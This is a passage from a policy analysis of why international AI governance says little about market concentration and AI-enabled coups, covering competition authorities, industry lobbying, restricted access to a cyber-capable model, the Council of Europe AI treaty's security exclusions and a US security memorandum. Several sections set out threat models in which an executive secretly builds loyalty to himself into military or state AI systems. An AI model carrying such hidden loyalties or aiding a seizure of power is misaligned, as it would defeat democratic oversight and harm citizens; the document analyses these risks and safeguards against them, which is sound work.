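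Governments with no AI industry to promote share the concern. Iraq, speaking for the G77 at the UN in September 2025, asked for meaningful steps to address disparities in AI infrastructure and skills. Kenya, a founding member of WAICO, refers to "data colonialism" in its national strategy. Some countries have not chosen a side. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later, perhaps because it wanted more than one supplier.

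A large state's motives are harder to judge, because rivalry and sincere concern often lead to the same policies. China encourages open-source AI, which lets poorer countries run and adapt models themselves but also helps Chinese developers win users from American ones. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on training programmes and seminars over five years, and promised 30 countries the use of an AI weather-warning system. The warning system could save lives and still leave those countries dependent on China if only Chinese engineers could maintain it. SESEC, which follows Chinese standards policy for European bodies, says it is an open question whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese-led standards.

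A commitment that required a state to give something up would be more convincing evidence, because a state that opposed dependence only when its rival was the supplier would not make one. China could promise not to use mineral exports as leverage, and the United States could promise the same for chips and models. Either could fund systems that recipients are free to move to a competitor's hardware. WAICO's conduct will also be informative. Its agreement allows company donations with the Council's approval, so it will matter whether Chinese firms become major donors and whether the organisation ever criticises one of them.

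Even if BRICS and China are completely sincere about reducing dependence on foreign AI, doing so would not address the concentration of political power within a country. It might make that problem worse, since a foreign supplier that can refuse service to a junta is one of the few outsiders able to obstruct it, and a government with its own AI need not worry about that. Davidson and his co-authors propose buying military AI from several independent providers as a safeguard against coups. This would help with both problems, because no single supplier could then cut a poor country off. BRICS and WAICO are badly placed to recommend it because they have confined themselves to civilian AI.

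## Competition regulators, technology companies and antitrust

Governments discuss AI monopolies together mostly through their competition authorities, the agencies that enforce antitrust law. These agencies have described market concentration in AI in more detail than any summit declaration or the *Global Digital Compact*, and two American agencies joined in their fullest statement. But they deal with firms that harm customers and rivals, and the concentration of political power is outside their mandate.

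### Joint warnings from 2024 to 2026

In July 2024, the European Commission, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, the US Department of Justice and the US Federal Trade Commission issued the *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products*. It warns of three competition risks related to foundation models, the large models that many AI products run on. A few companies could control the chips, computing power, data and expertise that developers need. Firms that already dominate digital markets could extend their power into AI, for instance by controlling how it reaches customers. Large firms could also use investments and partnerships to "undermine or coopt competitive threats".

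The statement describes economic harms, namely higher barriers to entry, less disruptive innovation and fewer choices for customers. The agencies added that algorithms could help competitors fix prices, and that firms could deceive consumers when they collect data to train models. They touched on public life only in discussing writers and other content creators, who might find too few buyers for their work, which could harm "the free flow of information in the marketplace of ideas". The statement uses "entrench" several times, mainly about firms protecting a market position, so searches of official texts for entrenchment by rulers are likely to return false hits.

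The four agencies enforce the law independently and stressed that their decisions would remain "sovereign", so their statement belongs only marginally to the intergovernmental risk agenda. On 4 October 2024 in Rome, representatives of all the Group of Seven (G7) countries and the European Commission adopted a joint statement on AI and competition, which fits that agenda better. In the Bundeskartellamt's *G7 competition summit in Rome* (2024), Andreas Mundt, the head of the German competition authority, names risks to competition, intellectual property, consumer protection and data protection.

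The G7 competition summit in Ottawa in October 2025 dealt mainly with algorithmic pricing, the use of software to set prices. Autorité de la concurrence's *Canada hosts G7 Summit discussing competition issues related to algorithmic pricing* (2025) lists delegates from six of the seven countries and the European Union, but none from the United States. The Trump administration, which had replaced the officials who signed the 2024 statement, may have withdrawn, but the absence could equally be due to the US federal government shutting down for lack of funding on the day the meeting opened.

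Control of AI's inputs came up again in 2026. The French competition authority and the economy ministry hosted that year's G7 competition summit in Paris on 4 December, according to Autorité de la concurrence's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The G7 digital ministers (2026) had announced in May that the summit would cover "computing power, data, energy, and talent". The French authority also published a report on AI agents in July. MLex's *Emergence of AI agents needs close scrutiny, French antitrust enforcers say* (2026) describes the authority's concerns as large technology firms' stakes in newcomers, whether people can switch between AI services on their devices, and how agents choose their answers.

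### Why competition law leaves out political control

To block a merger or punish a dominant firm, a competition authority usually has to define a market, show that the firm has or would gain power in it, and show that the likely result is higher prices, fewer new entrants, lower quality or slower innovation. A general fear of the firm's power is not enough. Courts can check claims of economic harm against prices and sales records, but there is no accepted way to measure a company's influence over a parliament. Restricting authorities to economic harm also protects democracy. If they could judge political danger, a president could use them against the owner of a hostile newspaper.

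Still, the limit is partly a choice. When Senator John Sherman argued for the American antitrust act of 1890, he compared the power of the trusts to that of a king. American courts began to focus on consumer welfare in the late 1970s, under the influence of the legal scholar Robert Bork. Some of Bork's critics want to restore the older political purpose.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of market concentration, can miss a concentration of political power. It is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. If an army buys its AI from five equally large suppliers, the index is 5 × 20², or 2,000. If two of them merge, it rises to 40² + 3 × 20², or 2,800, and an authority might step in. If the president instead gets all five to train their systems to obey him personally, the index stays at 2,000. Competition law would hardly apply to the president in any case,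 since it mostly covers businesses and he isn't selling goods or services.

Antitrust enforcement could make a coup harder as a side effect, by keeping in business the independent suppliers of military AI that Davidson and his co-authors want. But it could also hinder safety. If the leading laboratories agreed to hold back a dangerous model, an antitrust lawyer might see a conspiracy to restrict supply. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that in September 2026 Europe's top enforcer presented competition as a way to reduce AI's risks, while a senior American official wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. The specialists in the MIT survey, by contrast, rated competitive dynamics among the most severe AI risks.

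### What the technology industry asked for

Company resistance explains the absence only if firms objected to wording that then became weaker. Truth on the Market's *U.S. Antitrust Enforcers Should Reject AI Interventionism*, a reply promoted by the International Center for Law & Economics, an American research centre, openly opposed the July 2024 statement. But that reply came from a research centre rather than a company, and it was addressed to American enforcers.

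The *Global Digital Compact* offers a better test, because industry took part in the drafting over several months. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body in Washington, sent written comments on the zero draft and testified on that draft and the first and third revisions, according to CCIA (2024). The sentence on market power first appeared in the first revision, so the association had at least two chances to oppose it. The association says its comments and testimony aimed for wider participation, support for innovation and less fragmented policy. On the day of adoption, it regretted the "watering down of language on internet shutdowns and human rights" but did not mention market power.

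Governments kept the sentence on market power almost unchanged but weakened the wording on internet shutdowns, though the association wanted that wording kept. This is close to the opposite of what would be expected if company resistance had shaped the text. Online businesses lose money during shutdowns, so the association's regret fits its members' interests as well as their customers' rights.

The industry's requests went further in 2026. CCIA made a written submission to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brought governments, companies and other groups together in Geneva in July. CCIA asked for industry to take part "on equal footing with governments" and for the Dialogue to support cooperation "without seeking to establish binding frameworks or negotiated outcomes". It also opposed rules that make companies store data locally, use local computing infrastructure, disclose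 source code or pay for public data used in training.

Some governments see local data and computing rules as a way to depend less on foreign suppliers. The association opposed these rules, which could also reduce the concentration of power between states, mainly on the grounds that they raise costs and hurt small firms most. Its submission never mentions market power or antitrust. When asked in the UN questionnaire whether the official themes had missed anything, the association named AI adoption.

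The request for no negotiated outcomes could matter more than any objection to a particular phrase, because governments can't name monopoly or coups as a shared risk at a meeting where they negotiate no text. But the association assumes in its submission that the Dialogue will end in a chair's summary, so it was probably defending an arrangement that governments had already chosen.

Other industry groups also left market power out of their statements. The *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) from AfICTA, an alliance of African technology businesses, lists seven priorities for governments. At the G7, the Tech7, a group of trade associations, adopted a declaration that covers eight subjects, according to techUK's *TECH7 2026 Joint Statement* (2026).

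| Industry text | Requests or subjects | Market power | Wording it could have opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCIA on the Compact, September 2024 | A bigger role for industry; data flows across borders; regret over weaker wording on shutdowns | Not mentioned | The Compact's sentence on market power |
| CCIA to the UN Dialogue, 2026 | Voluntary standards; no binding frameworks; fewer local data and computing rules | Not mentioned | None, as there was no draft text |
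| AfICTA, July 2026 | Energy and data centres, access to data and compute, skills, flexible rules | Not mentioned | None, as there was no draft text |
| Tech7, May 2026, from techUK | Cybersecurity, data flows, supply chains, quantum technology, small businesses | Not one of the eight subjects | The digital ministers' welcome for the competition summit |

These texts document lobbying over the Compact and the form of the Dialogue, but no request to remove or soften wording on market power. Firms may have made such requests in private, or kept quiet because a public objection would draw attention to the subject. They may also have thought a non-binding sentence harmless and saved their effort for the regulators and courts that can fine them or break them up. This last explanation seems the most likely for the Compact, because its sentence on market power carried no commitment.

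Resistance from firms is an even weaker explanation for the absence of coups and entrenchment from intergovernmental agendas. A sentence against using AI to seize control of a state would not harm most companies, and the association wanted firmer human rights language in the Compact. Companies might resist specific safeguards, such as outside audits for hidden loyalties, but no draft of the Compact contained such safeguards.

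### Company leaders at the summits

In June 2026, France gave technology executives a place at the G7 leaders' summit in Évian, a step that Tanner and colleagues call unprecedented. The theme of the working lunch was the "safe, rapid and effective deployment" of AI. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) listed the expected guests as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the heads of smaller developers from Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Britain. The guest list therefore included possible alternatives to the American companies.

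Li (2026), in *G7 AI talks reveal trust gap behind US model power*, describes the large companies' message at the talks as a call for global rules on frontier AI, and adds that American strategic interests increasingly shape such rules. Companies can support safety rules and still oppose limits on their market share. Some safety rules favour large firms, which can afford to comply more easily than small ones.

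In July, Rwanda's president, the head of Salesforce and the head of the UN's telecommunications agency launched a more lasting arrangement, the AI for Good Global Commission. It has about 44 members. Tanner and colleagues list presidents and prime ministers alongside executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. At its first meeting, on 8 July, the commission set its priority as connecting the 2.2 billion people still offline. This would narrow the AI divide and also bring new customers to companies that sell chips and cloud services.

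Access alone does not prove that companies influenced a text. Proof would require something like a draft from before the companies spoke, a record of what they asked for, and a later draft containing the requested change. Nobody has published these documents for the G7 texts of 2026. DIGITALEUROPE's *Tech7 Joint Declaration* (2026) is dated 28 May, the day before the digital ministers met, which left little time for it to change their declaration. Trade bodies may have made the same points earlier, however. The ministers thanked the Tech7 and the Business 7, but they also thanked groups representing trade unions, young people and think tanks.

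### Who got Mythos first

Anthropic's handling of its model Mythos is an example of private control over a strategic capability. In 2026, the company judged the model too dangerous for general release because it could find and exploit software weaknesses without human help. The UK's AI Security Institute found in its own tests that Mythos could carry out multi-stage attacks. Anthropic limited access to its staff and a small group of customers, then added selected partners under a programme called Project Glasswing. The partners, which included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google and the bank JPMorgan Chase, were to use the model for defence.

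Anthropic had a strong security case for sharing Mythos without releasing it publicly. The company warned that securing the world's digital infrastructure could take years, while AI might advance substantially within months. A public release would have given attackers and defenders the tool on the same day. Sharing Mythos also made it less exclusive than keeping it in-house would have.

But a private company decided whose systems to protect first, and governments had not agreed on any criteria for the choice. An electoral commission in a small country might need the same protection but had no say in the decision. *AI-Enabled Coups* treats exclusive access to cyber capabilities as one way to prepare a seizure of power, for instance by disabling military systems that could be used to resist it. There is no sign that anyone at Anthropic had such a purpose, but the example shows how much depends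 on the company's intentions.

A competition authority could have asked whether the choice of partners put rivals of Amazon and Google at a disadvantage, since both companies have invested in Anthropic and the July 2024 statement names investments and partnerships as a risk. It would have had no particular reason to ask about the electoral commission.

The US government soon showed that it could override a company's decisions about whether foreigners can use its models. In June 2026, Chan reports, the Trump administration barred non-Americans from two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing an unspecified national security concern. Anthropic complied by suspending both models for all customers. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify".

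The G7's response dealt with that dependence between countries. *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026) reports that leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models. Such a scheme could help an allied government defend its networks, but it would not restrict how that government or the American one used the models at home.

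A company's control over its models can also protect people from their own government. Tanner and colleagues describe a US presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. If a president wanted to use AI unlawfully, a supplier's refusal could be one of the few remaining obstacles, and the memorandum makes refusing more expensive.

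### A subject divided among forums

The division of work among forums is a good explanation for why market concentration is nearly absent from AI risk agendas. In their May 2026 declaration, the G7 digital ministers wrote about design flaws, weak cybersecurity, and malicious actors who might use AI for hacking or for chemical, biological and radiological weapons. They explicitly left competition in AI inputs to the competition summit. In June, the leaders divided the work further by asking finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets. Someone who read only the ministers' list of risks might wrongly conclude that the G7 had overlooked monopoly.

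The same explanation works less well for political concentration, because none of these groups is responsible for it. Suppose an army buys its AI from one company, whose chief executive has secretly made the system loyal to himself. All of these officials could do their jobs well without checking whom the system obeyed. Competition officials would look at whether other suppliers had a fair chance to win the contract. Cybersecurity experts would look for ways that outsiders could break in, and finance officials would have little reason to examine the system at all. The digital ministers' phrase "malicious actors" could cover the chief executive, but their examples suggest they had hackers and weapon makers in mind.

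Dividing the work this way makes such a gap easier to miss, but governments wrote the mandates and could add to them. The digital ministers had an opportunity to do so when they encouraged public bodies to adopt AI faster, under procurement guidelines meant to secure transparency and "government accountability practices". For civilian systems at least, such guidelines could require several independent suppliers or tests for hidden loyalties, but military purchases would have to be addressed in another forum.

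The division of work can explain why intergovernmental risk agendas omit coups and entrenchment only if some other body has taken them up. Competition authorities have not, and their legal powers give them little scope to do so. Human rights bodies and regional organisations are better candidates, since some already have rules about how governments may take and keep office.

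## The Council of Europe treaty and exemptions for national security

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted the Framework Convention on AI in 2024. It is the first binding international treaty on AI and the agreement most likely to address the concentration of political power. The treaty would require governments to protect the separation of powers and the independence of judges from the misuse of AI. But they could exempt their national security activities, and the treaty doesn't cover national defence at all. Its requirements are therefore weakest for the intelligence services and armies that a coup would probably depend on.

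### What the treaty requires

Article 5 of the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) requires each party to take measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions and processes, including the separation of powers, judicial independence and access to justice. A second paragraph covers fair access to public debate and people's ability to form opinions freely. In the preamble, governments oppose the use of AI for "repressive purposes", including unlawful surveillance and censorship. The summit declarations are all less direct about what a state might do to its own citizens.

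The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), which accompanied the treaty, lists what governments might protect under Article 5, including free elections, a range of political parties and "effective oversight of the executive branch". A leader who used AI to entrench himself would damage almost everything on that list. The treaty never mentions coups or entrenchment by name, and the dangers the report describes are mostly disinformation, biased decisions, interference with court rulings and illegal surveillance. Even so, a lawyer could argue that Article 5 covers an AI-enabled coup without straining its meaning.

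Negotiators finished the treaty's text a year before *AI-Enabled Coups* appeared. They evidently needed neither the new research nor a documented case to write a clause on the concentration of political power. This weakens two explanations for the silence in other forums, that the issue is too new and that the evidence is too thin. The explanation that forums divide the work among themselves seems more plausible by comparison, since democracy and the rule of law are part of the Council of Europe's mandate.

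The clause requires governments only to "seek to ensure" a result, not to achieve it. Most articles let governments "adopt or maintain" measures, and the explanatory report confirms that existing laws or non-binding guidance may be enough. A government could therefore cite its constitution as compliance and ratify the treaty without changing anything.

### Looser duties for companies

Governments must apply the treaty to their own AI and to that of private firms acting on their behalf. For all other firms, they need only "address risks and impacts", either by applying the treaty's principles or by taking "other appropriate measures", which can be voluntary. Each government must declare its choice. Norway chose the principles and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU will apply the principles through its AI Act.

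The first draft, published in June 2022, would have applied to public and private actors. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, compares the published drafts and finds that direct regulation of companies disappeared in July 2023. The treaty doesn't address market concentration either. According to the explanatory report, it "does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects" of AI.

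Governments accepted direct duties for themselves and looser ones for companies, which does not fit well with the simple version of the explanation based on governments' own interests. Consensus drafting or company resistance would explain the change between drafts. In *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence*, the civil liberties group Statewatch published comments on the first draft from corporations as well as governments and campaigners. These comments show that companies took part, but not that they caused the change.

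### One ratification

The treaty is not yet in force. By late October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed it, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, which the EU is not. It would take effect between three and four months after this requirement is met.

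Fifteen signatories are members of the Council of Europe. The others are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay, which all helped to negotiate the text. The only member states outside the EU that have not signed are Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey. Georgia signed on the first day, although its government is often accused of weakening democratic checks, so the absence of other governments facing the same accusation may not be significant.

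The EU's ratification of the treaty does little to address the risk of coups, because the EU has no army of its own and its founding treaties leave national security to the member states.

### A president who replaces his officials

Suppose the treaty is in force and the president of a country bound by it wants to stay in office after his term ends. He expects many officials to refuse unlawful orders, so he replaces them with AI systems that follow his instructions. His legal duties would depend on which officials he replaced.

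| Whom the AI replaces | Duties under the treaty | What could remove them |
|---|---|---|
| Election officials and prosecutors | All of them | A claim that their work protects national security |
| Police officers | All of them, for ordinary policing | A claim that unrest threatens national security |
| Intelligence officers | None that the government must apply, on the broadest reading of the exclusion | The national security exclusion, though lawyers disagree about its conditions |
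| Soldiers | None | The defence exclusion, which has no conditions |

In the election office, the government would have to assess the system's risks to democracy, document them and keep monitoring them. It would also have to give people affected by the system enough information to contest its decisions, and somewhere to complain. An independent body would have to oversee compliance. If the software started rejecting opposition candidates, the government would probably breach several articles.

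But the treaty would not stop the president from replacing the officials. Governments automate office work all the time, and no article requires them to keep people who can refuse an order. The 2022 draft included a right to human review, but Stoyanova reports that negotiators removed it the following year. Reviewing individual decisions would not have stopped a coup, but it would have kept some people in a position to object. The treaty also requires each government to consider whether to ban uses of AI that it thinks are incompatible with democracy, and in this case the president's own government would decide.

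Police use of AI is harder to classify. The explanatory report keeps regular law enforcement within the treaty, including action against threats to public security, as long as national security is not at stake. But the treaty doesn't define national security, so a president could try to escape its rules by calling demonstrators terrorists.

Other countries could do little about it. The treaty has no court, and governments are supposed to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. A conference of the parties can make recommendations and restrict the participation of a state that has left the Council of Europe over a serious violation of its principles. The president could also withdraw from the treaty on three to four months' notice. Citizens of the 46 member states could still complain to the European Court of Human Rights under the older European Convention on Human Rights,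 but Americans, Canadians and Japanese could not.

A company could also prepare a coup by hiding its chief executive's instructions in a model during development. The treaty does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with rights or democracy. The explanatory report says that once the company released the model, its design and development would in principle have to comply too. But someone would then have to find the hidden instructions, and if the company had no state contract, its government might be relying on voluntary measures to find them.

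### Where lawyers disagree

Under the national security paragraph, a party "shall not be required to apply" the treaty to AI activities that protect its national security interests, "with the understanding that" these activities are consistent with international law and respect the country's "democratic institutions and processes".

*Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, calls the treaty's paragraph on national security a "blanket exemption". EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects in *Council of Europe approves AI Convention, but not many reasons to celebrate* that states can exclude every AI system they use for national security. The European Commission's 2025 proposal on the treaty puts more weight on the paragraph's qualification, saying that national security activities "must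 be, in any case," consistent with human rights law and respectful of democratic institutions.

The difference matters if the president's intelligence service uses AI to find material for blackmailing judges. On the broad reading, the service can skip the risk assessments, documentation and independent oversight, and the qualification only restates duties the government already has under other law. A stricter lawyer could argue that respect for democratic institutions is a condition of the exemption, so the service would lose the exemption by attacking the courts, and all the treaty's duties would apply. Neither the Commission's passage on the exclusion nor the explanatory report goes that far.

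The most natural reading is probably in between. The service could ignore the treaty's procedures but would still have no right to attack the judges. But those procedures are how anyone outside the service might learn about the blackmail.

The explanatory report makes the qualification less certain by describing the protected institutions "as provided for in their domestic legislation in compliance with applicable international law". A president who had packed the constitutional court would cite the reference to domestic legislation, while his opponents would cite the requirement to comply with international law. The explanatory report is also not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, as Stoyanova points out.

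The defence exclusion is simpler and wider than the national security exemption. Matters relating to national defence "do not fall within the scope" of the treaty, with no condition about democracy, though other international law still applies. A lawyer could reasonably argue that soldiers or robots surrounding a parliament are not engaged in national defence, which usually means protection from an outside enemy. But the robots would have been made loyal to the president earlier, while they were still an ordinary defence project. Safeguards would have been needed at that stage, when the treaty did not apply.

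### Other exclusions and the talks on military AI

The EU and the United Nations have drawn similar boundaries.

| Text | What it leaves out | Protection for democracy in the exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Framework Convention, 2024 | National security, if a government chooses; national defence, always | For national security only |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | None |
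| Global Digital Compact, 2024 | Military matters | None |
| General Assembly resolution 79/325, 2025 | Military matters | None |

The word "exclusively" narrows the EU's exclusion. If a police force and an intelligence service used the same system, the Act would still cover the police work. The two UN texts exclude only the military, so neither prevents governments from discussing how an intelligence agency or a riot squad uses AI. Under Resolution 79/325, which set up the UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI, both bodies can examine many of the methods a leader might use to entrench himself, but not military ones such as a robot army.

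The separate talks on military AI have mostly not taken up AI-enabled power concentration either, because they are about war. States have negotiated over autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. A 2001 amendment extended the treaty to civil wars but not to riots and other internal disturbances. A coup in which robots sealed off the parliament and nobody fought back would probably count as a disturbance. The amendment does allow states to give a new protocol on autonomous weapons a wider scope.

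The broader texts on military AI are no more specific, and none of them mentions coups. General Assembly resolution 79/239, adopted in December 2024, affirms that human rights law applies to military AI, which would include its domestic use, but the resolution is about international peace and security. A political declaration that the United States launched in 2023 calls for a responsible human chain of command, but an army of robots that took orders from the president through his generals could meet that standard.

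The division of work between civilian and military talks therefore explains less than it seems to, because neither covers an army's use of AI against its own government. Negotiators on civilian AI leave armies to the military talks, whose participants concentrate on how armies fight other armies.

### An old and routine exemption?

The exclusions may have nothing to do with coups. Governments have exempted national security from international agreements for generations. The 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets countries withhold information and restrict trade to protect essential security interests, and nobody thinks this was meant to make coups easier. *The AI Convention*, an article in the trade publication SecurityWeek, described the new treaty's exclusions as the usual ones, needed to satisfy many nations.

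This reading is convincing for national defence, because the drafters took the wording from the Council of Europe's 1949 founding statute, which already excluded defence from the organisation's scope.

The statute has no such rule about national security, so the drafters could choose whether to exempt it. During the negotiations, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL 2023) argued that a blanket exemption was unjustified because human rights treaties usually let governments restrict some rights for security reasons only if the restriction is clearly based in law, necessary and proportionate. Judges can then review whether a restriction meets those conditions. In Klass v. Germany (1978), a case about secret surveillance, the European Court of Human Rights accepted the German law but warned that such powers could destroy democracy on the ground of defending it. Full exclusions for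 national security are routine in trade law but much less common in human rights law.

Intelligence agencies cannot publish how they use AI to find foreign spies, but this need for secrecy would justify only a narrower exemption. The treaty already allows for such secrecy, because governments may give information about an AI system to authorised bodies and share it with affected people only "where appropriate and applicable". Negotiators could have kept the requirement to assess the risks of security systems and had the assessments sent to a judge or a parliamentary committee with security clearance.

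They may also have wanted more countries to join. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty* describes a common trade-off in human rights treaties: stricter terms lead fewer states to ratify. If so, this has not worked well so far, with one ratification in more than two years, though stricter terms might have reduced the number of signatures too.

### What the negotiating record shows

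The public record does not show why governments wanted the national security exclusion. Stoyanova found that the documents from the committee's ten plenary sessions do not show what individual states wanted, and that the smaller drafting sessions were confidential. When she asked for the preparatory papers in April 2025, the secretariat told her they were not public. Governments' comments on the first draft leaked, but the biggest changes came later.

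Statewatch cites a report by the news site Euractiv that the committee shut campaigners out of the drafting at the request of the United States, which did not want countries' positions to become public. But the Council of Europe has kept papers from such negotiations confidential for decades, and in the 1960s it refused a proposal to publish them. The committee's chair defended the practice, saying that delegates must be able to take positions without being quoted.

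Governments kept the exclusion for national security even though they knew about the objections to it. In an open letter reproduced in ARTICLE 19's *EU AI Convention must not contain rights carve-outs*, campaigners asked them to reject blanket exemptions for national security. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, proposed limiting states' ability to set the treaty aside for security reasons, according to *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* by CAIDP, an AI policy research group.

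This is the best evidence in the record that governments were protecting their own freedom of action. Members of parliament, many of them in opposition, wanted a narrower exclusion than the ministers and diplomats representing the executive did. A president or prime minister has more to gain from unchecked use of AI for national security than a parliament does. Governments heard the objection, but that doesn't show why they rejected it. Some may have worried about exposing secrets or losing US participation, and a diplomat following standard instructions may not have thought about coups at all.

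### The American memorandum of June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, shows more openly how the US government wants to control its own security AI. It replaced an earlier national security memorandum and ordered military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster.

Like Tanner and colleagues, lawyers at Crowell & Moring describe the memorandum as aimed at companies that limit the government's use of their AI (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026). The memorandum does not quite say this, but it tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies whose repeated conduct is inconsistent with its policies. Under one of these policies, "no commercial entity or adversary" should be able to prevent the use of an AI system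 that American forces depend on, or to disable or secretly modify it. A company that enforced its own rules against certain uses could easily violate this policy. The order also covers subcontractors, and exceptions last no longer than a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* says the memorandum is largely considered a response to a legal battle involving the Pentagon.

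Such a rule makes sense because soldiers cannot depend on a system that its manufacturer might switch off during a battle. A company that could do that would also hold dangerous power over the state. The ban on secret modifications makes it harder for an executive to build a hidden loyalty into military AI. The memorandum also criticises dependence on single vendors and directs agencies to buy advanced models from several. Davidson and his co-authors recommend the same thing as a protection against coups. But having several suppliers is a weaker check on a president if none of them can refuse him.

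As written, the memorandum would not allow the president to demand help with a coup. It forbids censorship and unlawful surveillance, requires agencies to respect the Constitution, and defines the chain of command as serving a "lawful objective". The Arms Control Association, in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reports the surveillance ban alongside the power to end contracts. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, dismisses the promises about rights as "lip service". The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads responsible for keeping these promises and creates no right that a company or citizen could enforce in court, so in a constitutional crisis the people who gave an order might also decide whether it was lawful.

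The Framework Convention would probably not change this. Even if the United States ratified it, the government could invoke the exclusions for national security and defence.

The memorandum fits the explanation that governments are acting in their own interests, since it weakens an outside check on how the executive uses AI. But it cannot explain why governments wrote the treaty's exclusions, because negotiators finished the text two years earlier, when the United States had a different president. It is also the policy of only one country.

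The evidence supports a limited version of the explanation. Governments were willing to accept rules for AI in their courts, election offices and ordinary policing, and to mention the separation of powers in a binding treaty. They were much less willing to accept such rules for intelligence services and armies. It is unknown whether they had coups in mind, and their interests are mixed, since a president with a robot army also has to worry that the general who commands it could use it to seize power.

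## Regional rules against coups and the norm of non-intervention

Fear of coups has already led governments to write international rules about how rulers may take power. The African Union (AU) and the Organization of American States (OAS) can both suspend a member state after a coup, even though few matters are more domestic than who governs a country. Both organizations have been far more reluctant to punish leaders who manipulate the rules to stay in office. Governments therefore discuss coups despite concerns about sovereignty, but those concerns may help explain why they say so little about leaders entrenching themselves.

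### Article 2(7) and the Russian amendment

The UN's main legal basis for non-intervention is Article 2(7) of its Charter. It gives the UN no authority to "intervene in matters which are essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state" and does not require members to submit such matters to the UN for settlement. The exception is enforcement action under Chapter VII, which lets the Security Council respond to threats to peace.

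A diplomat who wanted to keep coups out of an AI declaration could cite Article 2(7) of the UN Charter, but the argument would be weak. The article restricts the UN, and the governments that met at Bletchley and Seoul were not acting as the UN. Even in a UN text, a sentence of concern about AI-enabled coups in general would hardly "intervene" in any particular country. The UN has gone much further than that. In 1994 the Security Council authorised a multinational force to remove Haiti's military rulers and bring back the elected president. In 2021 Secretary-General António Guterres complained of an "epidemic" of coups and urged the Council to act (Odinkalu, 2025, *A ruler's shield?*).

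Russia tried to strengthen the norm of non-intervention on the day the General Assembly adopted the *Global Digital Compact*. Together with Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea and Syria, it proposed adding a paragraph to the Pact for the Future, the declaration that contains the Compact. The United Nations' *Amendment to draft resolution A/79/L.2* (2024) would have cited Article 2(7) of the UN Charter and reaffirmed that the UN "shall not intervene" in a country's essentially domestic affairs. It would also have asked the Secretary-General to evaluate whether the UN's funds and programmes complied with this duty. The evaluation would have been new, but every member government had already accepted Article 2(7) by joining the UN.

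The Assembly never voted on the amendment itself. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African Group, moved that the Assembly take no action on it. Mexico supported the motion, complaining that nobody had raised the amendment during the negotiations. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, according to the United Nations' meeting record, *World Leaders Pledge Bold Action to Protect Present, Future Generations*. The amendment's six sponsors and Sudan voted against the motion. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation lists China, Cuba, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia among those that abstained. The Assembly then adopted the Pact without a vote, and TASS, the Russian state news agency, reported that Russia was distancing itself from the consensus on the Pact and the Compact.

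This is the most direct evidence in any of the cases that some governments care enough about non-intervention to press for it in a negotiation that covered AI. It also shows their limited influence, since seven governments could not get the paragraph considered, and China, which often defends sovereignty in its own statements, did not vote with them. ABC News' *UN nations endorse a 'Pact of the Future'* described the African Group's opposition as notable because Russia had gained influence in countries such as Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, all three of which had military governments at the time.

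But the 143 governments voted against reopening the text, not against non-intervention, and many could have accepted the first half of the paragraph. Russia's wording mentioned neither AI nor coups. None of the available drafts of the Compact mentioned coups either, so Russia had no such clause to resist, and the vote is not evidence of how governments would have reacted to one.

### What the African and American rules forbid

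African governments once took non-intervention much further. The Organization of African Unity (OAU), which the AU replaced in 2002, prohibited "interference in the internal affairs of states" in its founding charter. For about three decades, Odinkalu writes, its members treated how a government had come to power as that country's own business. Many had an interest in doing so, since seven of the 15 states that founded the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) in 1975 had military rulers at the time.

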